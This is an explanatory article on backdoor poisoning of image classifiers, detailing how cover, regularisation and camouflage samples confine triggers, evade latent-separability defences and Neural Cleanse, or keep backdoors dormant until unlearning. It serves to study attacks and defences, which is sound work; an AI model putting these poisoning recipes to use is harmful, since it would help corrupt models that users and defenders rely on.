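# Cover samples in backdoor attacks on image classifiers

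## Backdoor poisoning and how its effects are measured

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as the type of a road sign or the name of an employee. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable parameters that an algorithm tunes on thousands of labelled pictures. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with this training so that the classifier behaves normally on ordinary pictures but returns a label the attacker has chosen when a picture contains a particular pattern. The pattern is called the trigger, the chosen label is the target class, and the hidden rule that connects them is the backdoor.

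Work on backdoors in neural networks dates from 2017. In one of the first papers, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained detectors for US road signs to classify stop signs as speed-limit signs when a small image, about the size of a Post-it note, appeared at the bottom of the sign. They tried a yellow square, a bomb and a flower, and with each image the detector classified more than 90% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. On unmarked signs, the three corrupted detectors had average accuracies between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for an uncorrupted detector, so a buyer who checked only this accuracy would have had little reason to suspect a backdoor. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

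### How a backdoor gets into a classifier

Training starts from images that each have a recorded label. For every image, the network outputs a probability for each class and predicts the most probable one. A loss function measures how far the output is from the recorded label. Cross-entropy is the usual choice for images (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024, *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*). For a single image, it is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the recorded label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the total loss, and the developers then measure accuracy on test images not used in training.

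Nothing in this procedure checks whether the recorded labels are true. An attacker who can contribute images therefore takes some ordinary pictures, adds the trigger, changes their labels to the target class and puts them in with the rest. Such an image is a payload sample (many papers just write "poisoned sample" or "attack image"). Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, express the resulting training problem as one sum over both kinds of data. In slightly simplified notation, training looks for the parameters that minimise

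Σ L(f(x), y) over the clean samples + Σ L(f(x̃), t) over the payload samples,

where f is the network, L the loss, y the correct label of a clean image x, x̃ an image with the trigger, and t the target class. A network can make both terms small by learning the real task and also learning that the trigger means t. Gu and colleagues could see traces of this in a classifier of handwritten digits, whose first layer had developed filters dedicated to the trigger. In the road-sign detector they found no such filters, but they did find groups of neurons in a later layer that fired only when the trigger was present.

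To describe how the trigger gets onto the image, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, use a stamping formula:

A(x) = (1 − κ)·x + κ·δ

Here x is the clean image, δ is the pattern, and κ is a mask that holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The multiplication runs pixel by pixel. For example, a grey pixel might have a brightness of 100, on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and the pattern might be white, so δ = 255. A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel at 100, and a value of 1 replaces it with 255. A value of 0.2 gives 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 255 = 131, a somewhat lighter grey.

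A solid sticker has a mask of ones inside a small square and zeros everywhere else, while a faint picture laid over the whole photograph has a small mask value at every pixel. Some triggers do not fit the formula. WaNet, one of the attacks in Dunnett and colleagues' survey, slightly warps the image instead of adding a pattern to it.

A backdoor attack can succeed with very few payload samples. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) attacked face recognition systems trained on around 600,000 images. About 50 payload samples, fewer than one image in ten thousand, gave their trigger a success rate above 90%.

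### What the attacker controls

How worrying such a result is depends on what the attacker needed to get it. In a poisoning-only attack, the attacker supplies part of the training data and someone else trains the model. In the other common setting, the attacker also trains the model, for instance as a contractor or as the publisher of a ready-made model. Dunnett and colleagues call these threat models "data poisoning" and "outsourced training", while Guo and colleagues refer to partial and full control.

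An attacker who runs the training can alter the loss function, the learning settings and the whole dataset, while the user receives only the finished model to test or inspect. BadNets assumes this kind of attacker, and in some of its digit experiments, Gu and colleagues had to change the step size and batch size to get training to converge. An attacker who only contributes images cannot do this, so success rates from this setting do not necessarily carry over to poisoning-only attacks. However, a victim who does the training also has the poisoned dataset and can search it.

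Poisoning-only attackers differ in what they know. Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker with no knowledge of the model or of anyone else's training data. Tang and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows the network's architecture, the optimisation algorithm and its settings, but not the learned parameters. In *SCR*, a paper on finding poisoned samples, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) assume a malicious data contributor who can alter the contributed images and, if the attack requires it, their labels.

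Control over the labels matters because, if the victim's own staff label the incoming pictures, they will presumably label a stop sign with a sticker on it "stop sign", and the attacker will have no payload sample. Access to the images may be easier to get. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) warns in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that an adversary with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on.

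### Backdoors for every class and for chosen classes

Suppose a company replaces its entry badges with face recognition, and the backdoor's trigger is an unusual pair of glasses. In the simplest backdoor, the system identifies anyone wearing the glasses as the chief executive. Researchers call this backdoor source-agnostic because it works on images from any class.

Tang and colleagues describe a narrower backdoor, in which the model classifies a corrupt system administrator wearing the trigger as the chief executive but still correctly identifies other employees who wear it. This backdoor is source-specific, meaning that the attacker wants triggered images misclassified only if they come from one or more chosen classes, called source classes. Here the source class is the administrator. To keep the trigger from working on other classes, the attacker adds cover samples, which are training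 images that carry the trigger and keep their correct label.

A backdoor that works on inputs from any class is more useful to a group of attackers, because each of them can use it, but it is also easier to discover by accident. *CASSOCK* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2022) points out that when the trigger is an everyday object such as eyeglasses, innocent users with a similar pair can set it off, and someone will become suspicious if a face-recognition door lock identifies several employees as the chief executive. Making the trigger work on only one class prevents most of these accidents.

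### Clean accuracy, attack success and false triggering

Evaluating a source-specific backdoor requires three measures. Clean accuracy is the share of test images without the trigger that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images from the source classes that the model assigns to the target class. The false-trigger rate is the share of triggered test images from non-source classes that the model assigns to the target class. The attacker wants clean accuracy and the attack success rate to be high and the false-trigger rate to be low.

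The following results are invented for the example of the door with the crooked administrator. The rows for images with the trigger exclude pictures of the chief executive, because the target label is already correct for them.

| Test images | Number | Correct | Wrongly assigned to the chief executive | Assigned to another wrong person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger, all employees | 1,000 | 960 | 5 | 35 |
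| Trigger, administrator | 100 | 4 | 95 | 1 |
| Trigger, other employees | 400 | 372 | 20 | 8 |

Clean accuracy is 960/1,000, or 96%. The attack success rate is 95/100, or 95%. The false-trigger rate is 20/400, or 5%. The eight pictures in the last column are also misclassified, but they don't count toward the false-trigger rate because they do not open the chief executive's door.

The attack success rate depends on which images are counted in the denominator. For a source-agnostic backdoor, Guo and colleagues compute it over triggered images from every class except the target. The same calculation on this table gives (95 + 20)/500, or 23%, which would make an attack that did exactly what its maker wanted look like a failure. Reporting only the 95% would also be a mistake, because a source-agnostic backdoor could score just as high.

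*T-Backdoor* (2026), on attacks against networks that process event-camera data, reports a trigger that was meant to work only on inputs from three source classes. It reached an attack success rate of 79% but a false-trigger rate of 41%. Clean accuracy in the same experiment was 54% on the source classes, against 68% over all classes. Some of that gap may be because those three classes are hard to recognise, but an overall average can hide a drop in accuracy in the classes that the attacker tampered with.

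Papers use different names for the false-trigger rate. *T-Backdoor* uses "false trigger rate", *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (2023) uses "non-source class ASR" (for attack success rate), and *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) uses "suspicion rate". Tang and colleagues report a "misclassification rate (outside the source class)". Read literally, that phrase would also include misclassifications into classes other than the target, which would raise the figure in the table above from 5% to 7%.

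Wang and colleagues call this rate the "false positive rate", an unfortunate choice because the term already had other uses. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), it means how often an accessory other than the trigger activates the backdoor. Headbands and hats did so very often when the trigger was a bandana. In detection papers, such as the one by Yang and colleagues, it means the share of clean training samples that a detector wrongly flags. A false positive rate of 2% can therefore describe a precise attack, a distinctive trigger or a careful defence, depending on the paper.

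### The latent representation

These measures use only the model's output labels, while many defences examine what happens inside the model. A typical classifier consists of a long feature extractor, which turns the image into a vector of numbers called its latent representation, and a final layer, which converts the vector into class scores. Tang and colleagues write the vector as R(x) and the whole model as softmax(L(R(x))), where L is now the final layer (not the loss) and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because the final layer is simple, images that the model treats alike tend to have similar vectors. A defender can compute R(x) for every training image labelled "chief executive" and check whether the payload samples form a separate cluster, a tendency known as latent separability.

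### CIFAR-10 and GTSRB

Most of the evidence on cover samples comes from two public datasets. One is CIFAR-10, by Krizhevsky and two colleagues, which contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each class has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images.

GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, has 43 classes of road sign. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012), in *Man vs. Computer*, extracted its 51,840 images from about ten hours of video they recorded on German roads. They kept 30 frames of each physical sign as the car approached it, so the images are less varied than 51,840 photos of different signs would be. The classes contain different numbers of images. About 39,200 images are for training and 12,630 for testing.

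The same percentage of poisoned images can be a much larger share of the target class in GTSRB than in CIFAR-10. Two per cent of CIFAR-10's training set is 1,000 images, a fifth of the size of one class. Two per cent of GTSRB's is nearly 800 images, while an average class has only about 910, so payload samples could make up close to half of the target class if all the poisoned images carry the target label. The datasets also differ in how many classes the trigger should not affect. With one source class and one target class, CIFAR-10 has eight such classes and GTSRB has 41.

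Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, an even easier dataset of handwritten digits. Neither dataset's images look much like photographs from a modern camera. Only about a fifth of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a harder benchmark. In *SoK*'s own experiments, the effectiveness of defences varied substantially with the setup. Yang and colleagues still used CIFAR-10, along with the 100-class CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, in experiments published in November 2026.

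## How cover samples confine a trigger to its source classes

Making payload samples only from the source class is not enough to confine a trigger to that class. Tang and colleagues tried this on GTSRB, using 200 payload samples from a single class, about 0.5% of the data. When the trigger was added to images from all classes, the model assigned 54.6% of them to the target class.

That figure includes images from the source and target classes, but they can account for little of it, since two average-sized classes make up less than 5% of GTSRB. Even if the model classified all their images as the target class, it must have done the same to about 52% of the images from the other 41 classes.

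Tang and colleagues then varied the images in the payload. Using ten times as many images from one class, 2,000 in total, raised the share of all images that the trigger sent to the target by about 12 percentage points, to 67.1%. Drawing the 2,000 images from ten classes raised it another 29 points, to 95.8%. They also put the trigger on images with no class content, and at least 98.7% of these went to the target.

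Papers on backdoor detection call this spread "collateral damage". *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) measures it in CIFAR-10 models attacked with a single source class. The experimenters added the trigger to the 1,000 test images of each of the eight classes that were neither source nor target, and counted how many each model classified as the target. The counts were substantial in many of the models. *UMD* (2023) reports that after an attack with one source class, the trigger caused more than 80% of the images in several non-source classes to be classified as the target.

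*L-RED* (2020), a paper on backdoor detection, formally defines a class as suffering collateral damage if the trigger sends its test images to the target class significantly more often than the model confuses the two classes without the trigger. This excludes mistakes the model would make anyway, such as classifying a bird as an aeroplane. In one of the paper's experiments, two of the non-source classes suffered more collateral damage than the others.

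### Why a trigger spreads

A payload sample looks like any other picture of the source class except for the trigger, so only the trigger can account for its different label. Without cover samples, no training image shows which label is correct when the same trigger appears on another class. *L-RED* suggests that the model may then learn the trigger independently of the source class. Tang and colleagues call such a trigger dominant, meaning that it largely determines the latent representation whatever else is in the picture.

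Suppose a model gives every image 10 points for its true class and 0 for the others, then picks the class with the most points. If the trigger adds 12 points to the target class, the target beats the true class 12 to 10 for triggered images from every other class, not just the source class.

Alternatively, the trigger could add only 7 points and source-class features another 6. A triggered source image would then score 13 for the target and be classified as the target. A clean source image would score 6 and a triggered image from another class would score 7, so both would keep their labels. This is what the attacker wants. But both arrangements fit the clean and payload samples perfectly, so training on them does not favor this narrower one. If anything, the clean source images make it less likely, because they pair source-class features with a label other than the target.

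The example also suggests why the images without class content were classified as the target so reliably. Without a road sign, no class starts with 10 points, so even a weak trigger can give the target the highest score. The 98.7% therefore shows only that the trigger is sufficient when the image has no evidence for another class. The 54.6% is a better guide to its effect on real signs.

Using more source classes makes it harder to confine the trigger to them. If a model must classify ten kinds of sign as the target class when the trigger is present, relying on the trigger alone is simpler than learning ten separate combinations of trigger and sign.

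### The targeted contamination attack

Tang and colleagues' solution was to add the missing training images. Their targeted contamination attack, or TaCT, has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a trigger, a target class t, one or more source classes, and one or more other classes to supply cover samples.
2. The attacker makes payload samples from images of the source classes.
3. The attacker stamps the same trigger on images from the other chosen classes and leaves their labels alone. These are the cover samples.
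4. Both groups go into the training data, and the victim trains the model in the usual way.

With A(x) again standing for image x after stamping, the training set has three parts:

D_clean = {(x, y)}, where x is an ordinary image and y its correct label

D_payload = {(A(x), t)}, where x comes from a source class

D_cover = {(A(x), y)}, where x comes from a class chosen for cover and y is its correct label

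Training minimises one loss over all of them:

Σ L(f(x), y) over D_clean + Σ L(f(A(x)), t) over D_payload + Σ L(f(A(x)), y) over D_cover

Only the last sum, over the cover samples, is new compared with an ordinary backdoor attack. The attacker can add it without access to the training process and without falsifying any labels. If the victim's staff labelled the images correctly, the payload samples would lose the false labels they depend on, but the cover samples would still work because they need correct labels.

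In their main GTSRB experiments, Tang and colleagues used the following numbers.

| Part of the training set | Classes the images come from | Trigger | Recorded label | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | All 43 | No | Correct | About 39,200 |
| Payload | One source class | Yes | Target | 800 |
| Cover | Two other classes | Yes | Correct | 400 |

The payload samples amount to about 2% of the original data and the cover samples to about 1%. The cover ratio, the share of cover samples among all triggered training images, is 400/1,200, or one third. For CIFAR-10, Tang and colleagues used 1,000 payload samples and 1,500 cover samples from three classes, for a cover ratio of 0.6.

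In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) present a "mixed-label" attack as new. It is essentially the same construction, except that cover samples come from every class other than the source and target classes. They use equal numbers of cover and payload samples, so the cover ratio is 0.5. In their smallest CIFAR-10 attack, each group is 0.1% of the training set, or 50 images. Each of the eight remaining classes supplies about six cover samples if the attacker divides them evenly. They report that the attack causes much less collateral damage than ordinary relabelling.

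### What the model now has to learn

In the GTSRB setting, a model that looked only at the trigger could no longer fit the data. Of the 1,200 triggered images, two thirds have the target label. Suppose the 400 cover samples are split evenly between their two classes, so that each class accounts for one sixth of the triggered images. The best such a model can do is to give every triggered image a probability of 2/3 for the target and 1/6 for each cover class. Its loss is then −ln(2/3), or about 0.41, on each payload sample and −ln(1/6), or about 1.79, on each cover sample. Over all the triggered images this comes to

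800 × 0.41 + 400 × 1.79 ≈ 1,040.

Without the cover samples, the same model could reduce its loss on the triggered images to almost zero by assigning them all to the target class. With the cover samples, it can get close to zero only if it also uses what is on the sign. The attacker hopes the model will learn to assign an image to the target class if it has the trigger and shows the source class, and to ignore the trigger otherwise.

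The attack still works on the source class. Tang and colleagues tested TaCT with four triggers on GTSRB, CIFAR-10, a large ImageNet dataset and a face recognition dataset. Three of the triggers had attack success rates of at least 93% on all four datasets, and the fourth had rates between 81% and 85%. Clean accuracy stayed within about half a percentage point of an uncorrupted model's, except on CIFAR-10, where the four triggers reduced it by 0.5 to 3.7 points. Tang and colleagues also found that payload and clean samples of the target class were mixed together in the latent representation, and that several existing detection methods did badly as a result.

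Confining a trigger to its source classes can make the attack less successful. Wang and colleagues tested an existing source-specific attack on a face recognition model and found that its attack success rate was low when its false-trigger rate was low. The scoring example illustrates one possible reason. Suppose the cover samples reduce the trigger's contribution from 7 points to 3. The source-class features must now add more than 7 points, instead of more than 3, to get a triggered source image past 10. They must still add less than 10, or the model will misclassify clean source images. Real images of a class vary much more than the invented ones, which makes this narrower range harder to hit.

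Using more source classes also makes the trigger work more often on other classes, even with cover samples. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of source classes on GTSRB and CIFAR-10, both attack success and false triggering rose. They think this is probably because the model learns more source-agnostic behaviour. That fits the result without cover samples, where drawing the payload from ten classes made the trigger nearly universal.

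### Cases at the edge of the definition

Wang and colleagues define cover samples as images from non-source classes that contain the trigger but keep their original labels. A slightly broader definition drops the restriction to non-source classes. It is easier to apply across papers because not every attack has source classes, but it also includes some images that don't help confine the trigger.

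Suppose the target class is the chief executive. A picture of the chief executive wearing the trigger glasses, labelled "chief executive", is a cover sample because it carries the trigger and has the correct label. But a model that assigns every triggered image to the target class also classifies this picture correctly. Training on the picture therefore does not discourage that rule, and might even encourage it, because the picture pairs the trigger with the target label.

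*NT-ML* (2025), a paper on backdoor defence, describes clean-label attacks, in which the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class and changes no labels. The paper finds these attacks stealthier but less successful than attacks with false labels. They are presumably less successful partly because the model can already classify the images correctly from their ordinary content. Guo and colleagues describe a way around this, in which the attacker removes the features that mark the images as members of the target class before adding the trigger, so the model has to rely on the trigger to classify them correctly.

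Wang and colleagues' wording also allows target-class images as cover samples, since the target is a non-source class. Yang, Miller and Kesidis explicitly exclude them, which is better if the purpose is to confine the trigger to its source classes. If a paper includes them, its cover ratio overstates how many images help confine the trigger.

A triggered picture of the administrator that keeps the label "administrator" is also a cover sample under the broader definition. However, it contradicts the payload samples, which pair the same trigger and person with the label "chief executive".

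Suppose a share p of the triggered source-class images has the target label and the rest have the correct one. If the model cannot tell the two groups apart, it gives all of them the same probability q of belonging to the target class. With the remaining probability on the source class, its average loss is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

which is lowest when q = p. With 800 payload samples and 200 correctly labelled images from the same class, the model would learn to give triggered source images a probability of 0.8 for the target. It would still predict the target, because it picks the most probable class, but with less confidence. If the correctly labelled images outnumbered the payload samples, the prediction would flip and the backdoor would fail. A large network can also memorise individual training images, so the formula is a better guide to its behaviour on new ones.

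TaCT avoids the conflict by taking its cover samples from classes other than the source and target classes. An attack that draws cover samples at random from the whole dataset will include some from the target class and, if the attack has source classes, some from those too.

### Classes that supplied no cover samples

In the main GTSRB setting, 41 classes are neither source nor target, and only two of them supply cover samples. The attacker also needs the trigger to have no effect on the other 39, although no training images from those classes contain it.

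The loss does not guarantee this. In the scoring example, the model could keep a strong trigger that adds 12 points to the target's score and learn exceptions, so that the features of each of the two cover classes subtract 5 points. The table gives the target's score under the three possible arrangements. The model assigns an image to the target class if that score is above 10.

| Image | Trigger adds 12 | Trigger adds 7, source features add 6 | Trigger adds 12, cover-class features subtract 5 |
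|---|---|---|---|
| Source class, no trigger | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Source class, trigger | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| Class with cover samples, trigger | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| Class without cover samples, trigger | 12 | 7 | 12 |

The cover samples rule out the arrangement in which the trigger simply adds 12. They do not distinguish between the other two, which differ only on classes that never appeared with the trigger in training. Experiments are needed to determine which of the two a real network more closely resembles.

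Tang and colleagues' results suggest that most of the protection extends to classes without cover samples. With 2% payload samples and 1% cover samples on GTSRB, their misclassification rate outside the source class was 4.7%, and the attack success rate was 98%. If the cover samples had protected only their own two classes, the trigger should still have caused over half of the images in the other 39 to be misclassified, and the overall rate should have been around 50%. Even with ten cover classes, the rate should have been around 40%.

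Some of the 4.7% may not be due to the trigger, because the measure may also count ordinary mistakes, and this model got 3.5% of clean test images wrong.

However, a single overall rate can hide a failure in one or two classes. With 41 classes of equal size, a class in which the trigger always worked would add only 2.4 percentage points to the total. A rate of 4.7% could therefore mean that the trigger works occasionally in every class, or that it works almost always on one sign and rarely on the others. The second possibility is plausible because the damage is so uneven across classes when there are no cover samples. In the scoring example, a class that shared enough features with the source to earn 4 of its 6 points would reach 11 and be classified as the target. Speed-limit signs that differ by one digit seem the obvious candidates. Distinguishing the two possibilities would require false-trigger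 rates for each class, reported separately for classes with and without cover samples.

The mixed-label attack takes cover samples from every non-source class except the target, so it provides no evidence about whether protection carries over to classes without them. The attack doesn't depend on such carryover, but it requires images from all those classes.

### Poor confinement on event-camera data

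Taking cover samples from every non-source class does not guarantee success either. For example, the September 2026 experiment in *T-Backdoor*, mentioned earlier, had a false-trigger rate of 41%. It used CIFAR10-DVS, a dataset made with an event camera, which records when each pixel becomes brighter or darker rather than taking whole pictures. The triggers change only the timing of these recordings, by delaying them, changing their playback speed or swapping pairs of frames.

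The training set had the same three parts as in TaCT: clean recordings, relabelled recordings from three source classes, and triggered recordings from the other classes with their correct labels. The third part served as cover samples, but the trigger was still poorly confined to the source classes.

| Trigger | Attack success rate | False-trigger rate | Clean accuracy, all classes | Clean accuracy, source classes |
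|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 83.7% | 28.0% | 67.1% | 49.7% |
| Playback speed | 79.0% | 41.3% | 68.2% | 54.0% |
| Swapped frames | 80.7% | 26.8% | 67.4% | 51.7% |

The same kinds of trigger had success rates close to 100% on this dataset when they were not restricted to source classes. With the restriction, the attack's success rate on the source classes fell by roughly a fifth, and the attack still worked on between a quarter and two fifths of the recordings it was not meant to affect.

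Ordinary classification errors explain only a small part of the false triggering. The models misclassified about a third of clean recordings. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, fewer than 4% of clean recordings would have been classified as the target.

The difficulty of the dataset probably matters more. An uncorrupted model reached only 71% clean accuracy, compared with 96.4% for Tang and colleagues' uncorrupted GTSRB model. To confine a trigger, a model has to distinguish source classes from other classes, so a model that often confuses classes will also apply the backdoor to the wrong ones. Using three source classes may have added to the problem, as it did in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

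The choice of cover samples could have contributed too. *T-Backdoor*'s formula for them covers all non-source classes, including the target class. If the experimenters followed it literally and drew equally from each class, one cover sample in seven came from the target class and did not counter the spread. The paper does not report the number of cover samples, which may also have been too small. *T-Backdoor* concludes that source-specific attacks of this kind need changes to the training method.

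## Other training samples that carry a trigger and a correct label

Tang and colleagues used cover samples to make a backdoor narrower. Other attackers add triggered images with correct labels to the training data for different purposes, such as making a trigger work on every class or keeping it inactive until the attacker wants to use it. What the model learns depends largely on whether something in the images distinguishes the correctly labeled ones from the ones given the target label.

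### Regularisation samples

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, wanted a source-agnostic backdoor whose payload samples would not form a separate cluster of latent representations. They add the trigger to images drawn from all classes and choose each label at random. If t is the target class and y the correct label, the recorded label is

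t with probability 1 − η, and y with probability η.

In the Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch attacks, η is called the conservatism ratio, and the triggered images that keep their labels are called regularisation samples. Over many images, η is the same as the cover ratio. Adaptive-Blend lays a faint picture over the whole image and uses η = 0.5, so 150 payload samples come with about 150 regularisation samples. Adaptive-Patch uses small patches and η = 2/3, so the same payload comes with about 300. The attacker controls only these images and their labels, and the victim trains the model from scratch.

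Qi and colleagues give two reasons why this should bring payload samples closer to clean ones. If the trigger always outweighed everything else, the model could not fit the regularisation samples, so training discourages an overly strong trigger signal. The model also cannot learn the payload as a separate task that depends on the trigger alone.

Both reasons apply to TaCT as well, but TaCT's labels follow a rule. Photographs of the administrator in the trigger glasses are labeled "chief executive", while those of other employees in the same glasses keep their correct labels. A model can learn this rule and apply it to new photographs. Qi and colleagues' attack instead chooses at random which photographs of people in the glasses get the false label, whether or not they show the administrator. With no rule to learn, the model can fit these labels only by using details of individual pictures,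 such as the background of one and the lighting of another, which don't help it label new pictures.

By the formula in the previous section, such a model should give a new triggered image a probability of about 1 − η for the target class. This probability is about 1/2 for Adaptive-Blend, and the attack success rate was 52% when Qi and colleagues used the same trigger in training and at test time. For Adaptive-Patch it is about 1/3, but the attack succeeded 97.5% of the time because the attacker uses a stronger trigger at test time than in training.

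This backdoor is meant to work on images from every class, so a false-trigger rate doesn't apply to it. If the model still classifies a triggered image from a non-target class correctly, the attack has failed on that image, whereas in TaCT the attacker usually wants that result.

The paper's abstract says regularisation samples belong to classes other than the target, but its method draws them from all classes. Some therefore come from the target class and, as explained earlier, do not counteract the trigger. On CIFAR-10, these samples would make up about one in ten, or 15 of Adaptive-Blend's 150.

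### Wrong triggers with correct labels

*Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, 2020) requires the trigger to match the image. A second network, the generator, makes a different trigger for each image, and a trigger made for one image should not work on another. This hampers defenders who find a suspicious pattern and test it on other images. In the badge example, each employee would have glasses made to measure, and a colleague's pair would not work.

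Nguyen and Tran added a "cross-trigger mode" to training to teach the classifier this condition. About a tenth of the images carry their own trigger and the target label, and another tenth carry a trigger made for a different image and keep their correct label. The attack success rate was above 99% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. Mismatched triggers lowered accuracy from 99.3% to 96.8% on GTSRB and from 94.7% to 88.2% on CIFAR-10, but accuracy alone does not measure how many of the extra errors went to the target class.

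The attack trains the generator and the classifier together, so the attacker must control training, at least to prepare the generator. Qi and colleagues later compared attacks in which the victim does the training, and this one had a success rate of 97.5% on CIFAR-10. Presumably the attack still works if the attacker only trains the generator in advance.

WaNet, the attack that warps images, uses similar samples. Its trigger is a fixed map that specifies, for each pixel, where in the original image to take the colour from. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, first trained models on clean and payload images only. The backdoor worked, but the models had learned pixel-level traces of the warping instead of the warp itself. That made them detectable by Neural Cleanse, a defence that searches for the smallest pattern that makes a model assign images from any class to a given class, and flags the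 model if one class needs an unusually small pattern. A few scattered dots were enough to make these models predict the target class.

WaNet adds a "noise mode", in which images warped with a randomly altered map keep their correct labels. In its experiments, 10% of the training images were payload and 20% were in noise mode. The resulting CIFAR-10 model assigned 99.6% of images warped with the unaltered map to the target class. It classified 93.6% of randomly warped images correctly, close to its 94.2% accuracy on clean images. Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor when the model was trained without noise mode, but not when noise mode was added.

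WaNet's threat model assumes that the attacker has total control over training. But the noise mode changes only images, so in principle someone who just contributes data could use it. At the rates in the paper, that person would have to supply 15,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

Cross-trigger and noise-mode images are not strictly cover samples, because they carry the wrong trigger. These images limit which patterns activate the backdoor, while TaCT's cover samples limit which classes it affects.

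### Horizontal class backdoors

In *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2023) build backdoors that activate only when an image contains both the trigger and a feature irrelevant to the classifier's task. A smile, for example, is irrelevant to face recognition. A backdoored face-recognition system could identify anyone wearing the trigger as the chief executive, but only if they are smiling. Ma, Qiu and colleagues call such a backdoor "horizontal" because the feature appears across classes.

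The payload consists of triggered images with the feature. Triggered images without it keep their labels. Ma and colleagues call these cover samples, and they fit the full definition of the term. Their attack uses equal numbers of payload and cover samples, for a cover ratio of 0.5. The denominator of the false-trigger rate has to change here to the number of triggered images that lack the feature, whatever their class.

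The attack was tested both with an attacker who only supplies data and with one who also trains the model. The second attacker adds separate, weighted loss terms for payload and cover samples.

| Dataset and feature | Attack success, data only | False triggering, data only | Attack success, with training control | False triggering, with training control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, rain | 98.9% | 1.1% | 99.2% | 0.6% |
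| Faces, smile | 92.6% | 9.6% | 99.2% | 0.4% |
| Faces, open mouth | 93.8% | 8.2% | 98.4% | 2.8% |
| Faces, eyeglasses | 98.4% | 5.6% | 97.9% | 1.2% |

Control over training therefore helps the attacker but isn't necessary. Without it, the attacker needs many triggered images, which made up 12% of the training set for road signs and 15% for faces. When they made up only 1% on GTSRB, attack success fell to 72.4% and false triggering rose to 21.5%. The face results are less precise than they look because there were only 777 test images in total.

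Ma and colleagues suggest that eyeglasses are easier to learn than smiles or open mouths because they are in the middle of the face, the key region of the image. None of the three features is relevant to recognising people, whereas TaCT's condition is a class, which the model must learn to recognise anyway. The rain was probably an easy case because software added it to the pictures.

The feature can also set off the backdoor by itself. When the feature was eyeglasses and the attacker supplied only data, the model assigned 7.5% of pictures with eyeglasses but no trigger to the target class. The scoring example in the previous section had the same weakness, because features that add points to the target's score do so even without the trigger.

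### Camouflage for a dormant backdoor

Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation let people demand the deletion of their data. Machine unlearning means trying to remove the influence of particular records from a trained model, ideally leaving it as if it had never seen them. In *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2023) use unlearning to switch on a backdoor. The attacker contributes payload samples and triggered images with correct labels, which they call mitigation samples and most later papers call camouflage samples. The trained model largely ignores the trigger and passes inspection. The attacker then asks the provider to delete the camouflage samples, and the payload takes effect. The attack requires no control over training, but it works only if the provider honours the request.

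Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos (2025), in *ReVeil*, make camouflage samples by adding very faint random noise to triggered images. On CIFAR-10, a patch trigger had a success rate of 100% without camouflage, 63.4% with one camouflage sample per payload sample, and 17.7% with five. After they deleted the camouflage samples and retrained the model without them, the average success rate over four kinds of trigger was 99.3%.

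As in Qi and colleagues' attack, almost nothing distinguishes the triggered images with the target label from those with correct labels. When the two groups were equal in number, the other three triggers had success rates of 52% to 53%, as did Adaptive-Blend with a single trigger. With five correctly labelled images for each one with the target label, a model that always picked the more probable label would almost never choose the target. The actual rates were between 17% and 19%, close to the one in six triggered training images that had the target label. One would expect this of a network that memorises its training images and classifies a new image by the ones it resembles. But the average on GTSRB was only 6.6%, so the match may be partly luck.

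The noise has to be faint. When Alam and colleagues made it a hundred times stronger, the attack success rate before deletion rose from 17.7% to 33.6%, which they attribute to overfitting on irrelevant details. Strong noise may also let the model distinguish the noisy images from the other triggered images, so that it ignores the trigger on the former and responds to it on the latter. That would be useful in WaNet, but here the attack is meant to fail before deletion.

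Other versions require more from the attacker. *UBA-Inf* (Huang, Mao and Zhong, 2024) designs the camouflage using additional data and a substitute model. Huang, Mao and Zhong also found that a backdoor activated later lasted about four times as long as an ordinary one, which is gradually erased if the provider keeps training on new data. *BadFU* (2025) applies the idea to federated learning, where several participants train a shared model without pooling their data. One malicious participant trains on both payload and camouflage.

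### "Laundry" and the cover ratios compared

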